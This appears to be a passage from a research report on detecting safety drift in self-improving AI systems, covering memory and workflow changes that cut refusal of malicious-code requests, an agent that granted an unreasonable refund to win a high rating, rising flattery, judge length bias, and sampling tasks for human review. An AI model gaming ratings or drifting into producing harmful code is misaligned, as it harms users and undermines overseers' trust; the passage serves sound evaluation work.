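A self-improving system's behavior can also change without further training of its model. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B a memory of strategies from its earlier work on software problems. With this memory, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, compared with 99.4% before. Telling it to treat the memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The weights did not change, so clearing the memory should restore the original behavior.

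Such changes can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's safety was stable for about 50 rounds and collapsed by round 60. Its logs record that in between it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The researchers tested the agent on only ten questions every ten rounds, so the exact timing is uncertain. A related experiment with hand-written memories had a clearer control, in which the models had an empty memory and gave no unsafe responses.

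Selection can also alter behavior while the model stays the same. An automatic search for better coding workflows produced one that generates three answers and combines them. The system's refusal rate on malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favored detailed answers, including harmful ones. This step works much like a gate. The swap test runs the original memory or workflow with the later model, and the later memory or workflow with the original model, to show which part is responsible for the change. In Absolute Zero, the buffer of past tasks is a similar memory.

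### Controls for a test of dispositions

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of self-generated tasks from that of further training. A better design adds a control, a copy of the starting model that trains on a fixed anchor set for the same number of steps with the same algorithm. If flattering answers rise from 10% to 16% in self-play and from 10% to 14% in the control, only 2 of the 6 percentage points are attributable to the self-generated tasks. Each version needs several training runs, because traits can fluctuate even when a model trains on neutral data.

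The number of test questions determines how small a change the comparison can detect. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 independent answers from each model. Repeating a few questions many times is less informative than asking many different ones, because answers to the same question tend to be alike.

The judge can introduce its own errors. Yu and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. On the pairs designed around length, GPT-4o-mini chose the better answer 24% of the time without written criteria and 66% of the time with them. Written criteria raised average accuracy for all nine judges. This matters for self-play because Zhao and colleagues found that Absolute Zero's answers grew longer during training. A judge that favors length could report a change in honesty or helpfulness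 when only length has changed. Using written criteria and comparing answers of similar length both reduce this risk.

Finally, testing each checkpoint both with and without the system prompt from training would reveal traits that depend on it.

### Choosing tasks for people to read

Nobody can read 8,000 questions per iteration, but the drift measures can help choose a sample to read. One way is to cluster the old and new tasks together, then sample from clusters of mostly new tasks, clusters of mostly old tasks, and regions where the mix has hardly changed.

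New clusters show what the proposer has started to write. Readers can check whether these questions are valid, exploit a weakness in the reward, or differ in tone or purpose from earlier ones. Vanished clusters are easy to overlook because their tasks are absent from the latest iteration. For example, if questions whose correct answer is that there is not enough information disappear from the training set, the solver gets less practice at admitting this, which could affect its honesty. If the proposed set still contains such questions, the gate has removed them. Otherwise, the proposer has stopped writing them.

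Reading questions from the regions that appear unchanged checks the drift measure. An encoder may place two questions close together even though one now contains a misleading suggestion or a different stated purpose. If readers find important changes in one of these regions, its low drift score is not reliable.

Because the sample favors unusual tasks, its raw totals will be misleading. Suppose new clusters hold 10% of the current tasks and unchanged regions hold the other 90%, and a reader checks 20 tasks from each. If 5 tasks from the new clusters and 1 from the unchanged regions have a problem, the raw rate is 6 in 40, or 15%. Weighted by the size of each group, the estimate is 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 5% = 7%. If the reader finds no problems in 20 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Finding none in 100 tasks lowers that limit to about 3%.

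Readers should not know which iteration a task comes from, because they may otherwise find the changes they expect. They also need to see the answers used in training, because flaws such as insecure code may appear only there. Even careful reading will miss hidden signals like those in the teachers' number lists.

All of this depends on what the developers have saved. For systems that modify themselves, Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every change, tagged checkpoints that are known to be safe, and a safety test before each update takes effect. Tracing a shift in the tasks also requires the rejected proposals, the prompts and examples that the proposer received, and the solver's individual answers. Without the rejected proposals, a reader can't tell whether a missing kind of question was filtered out or never written.
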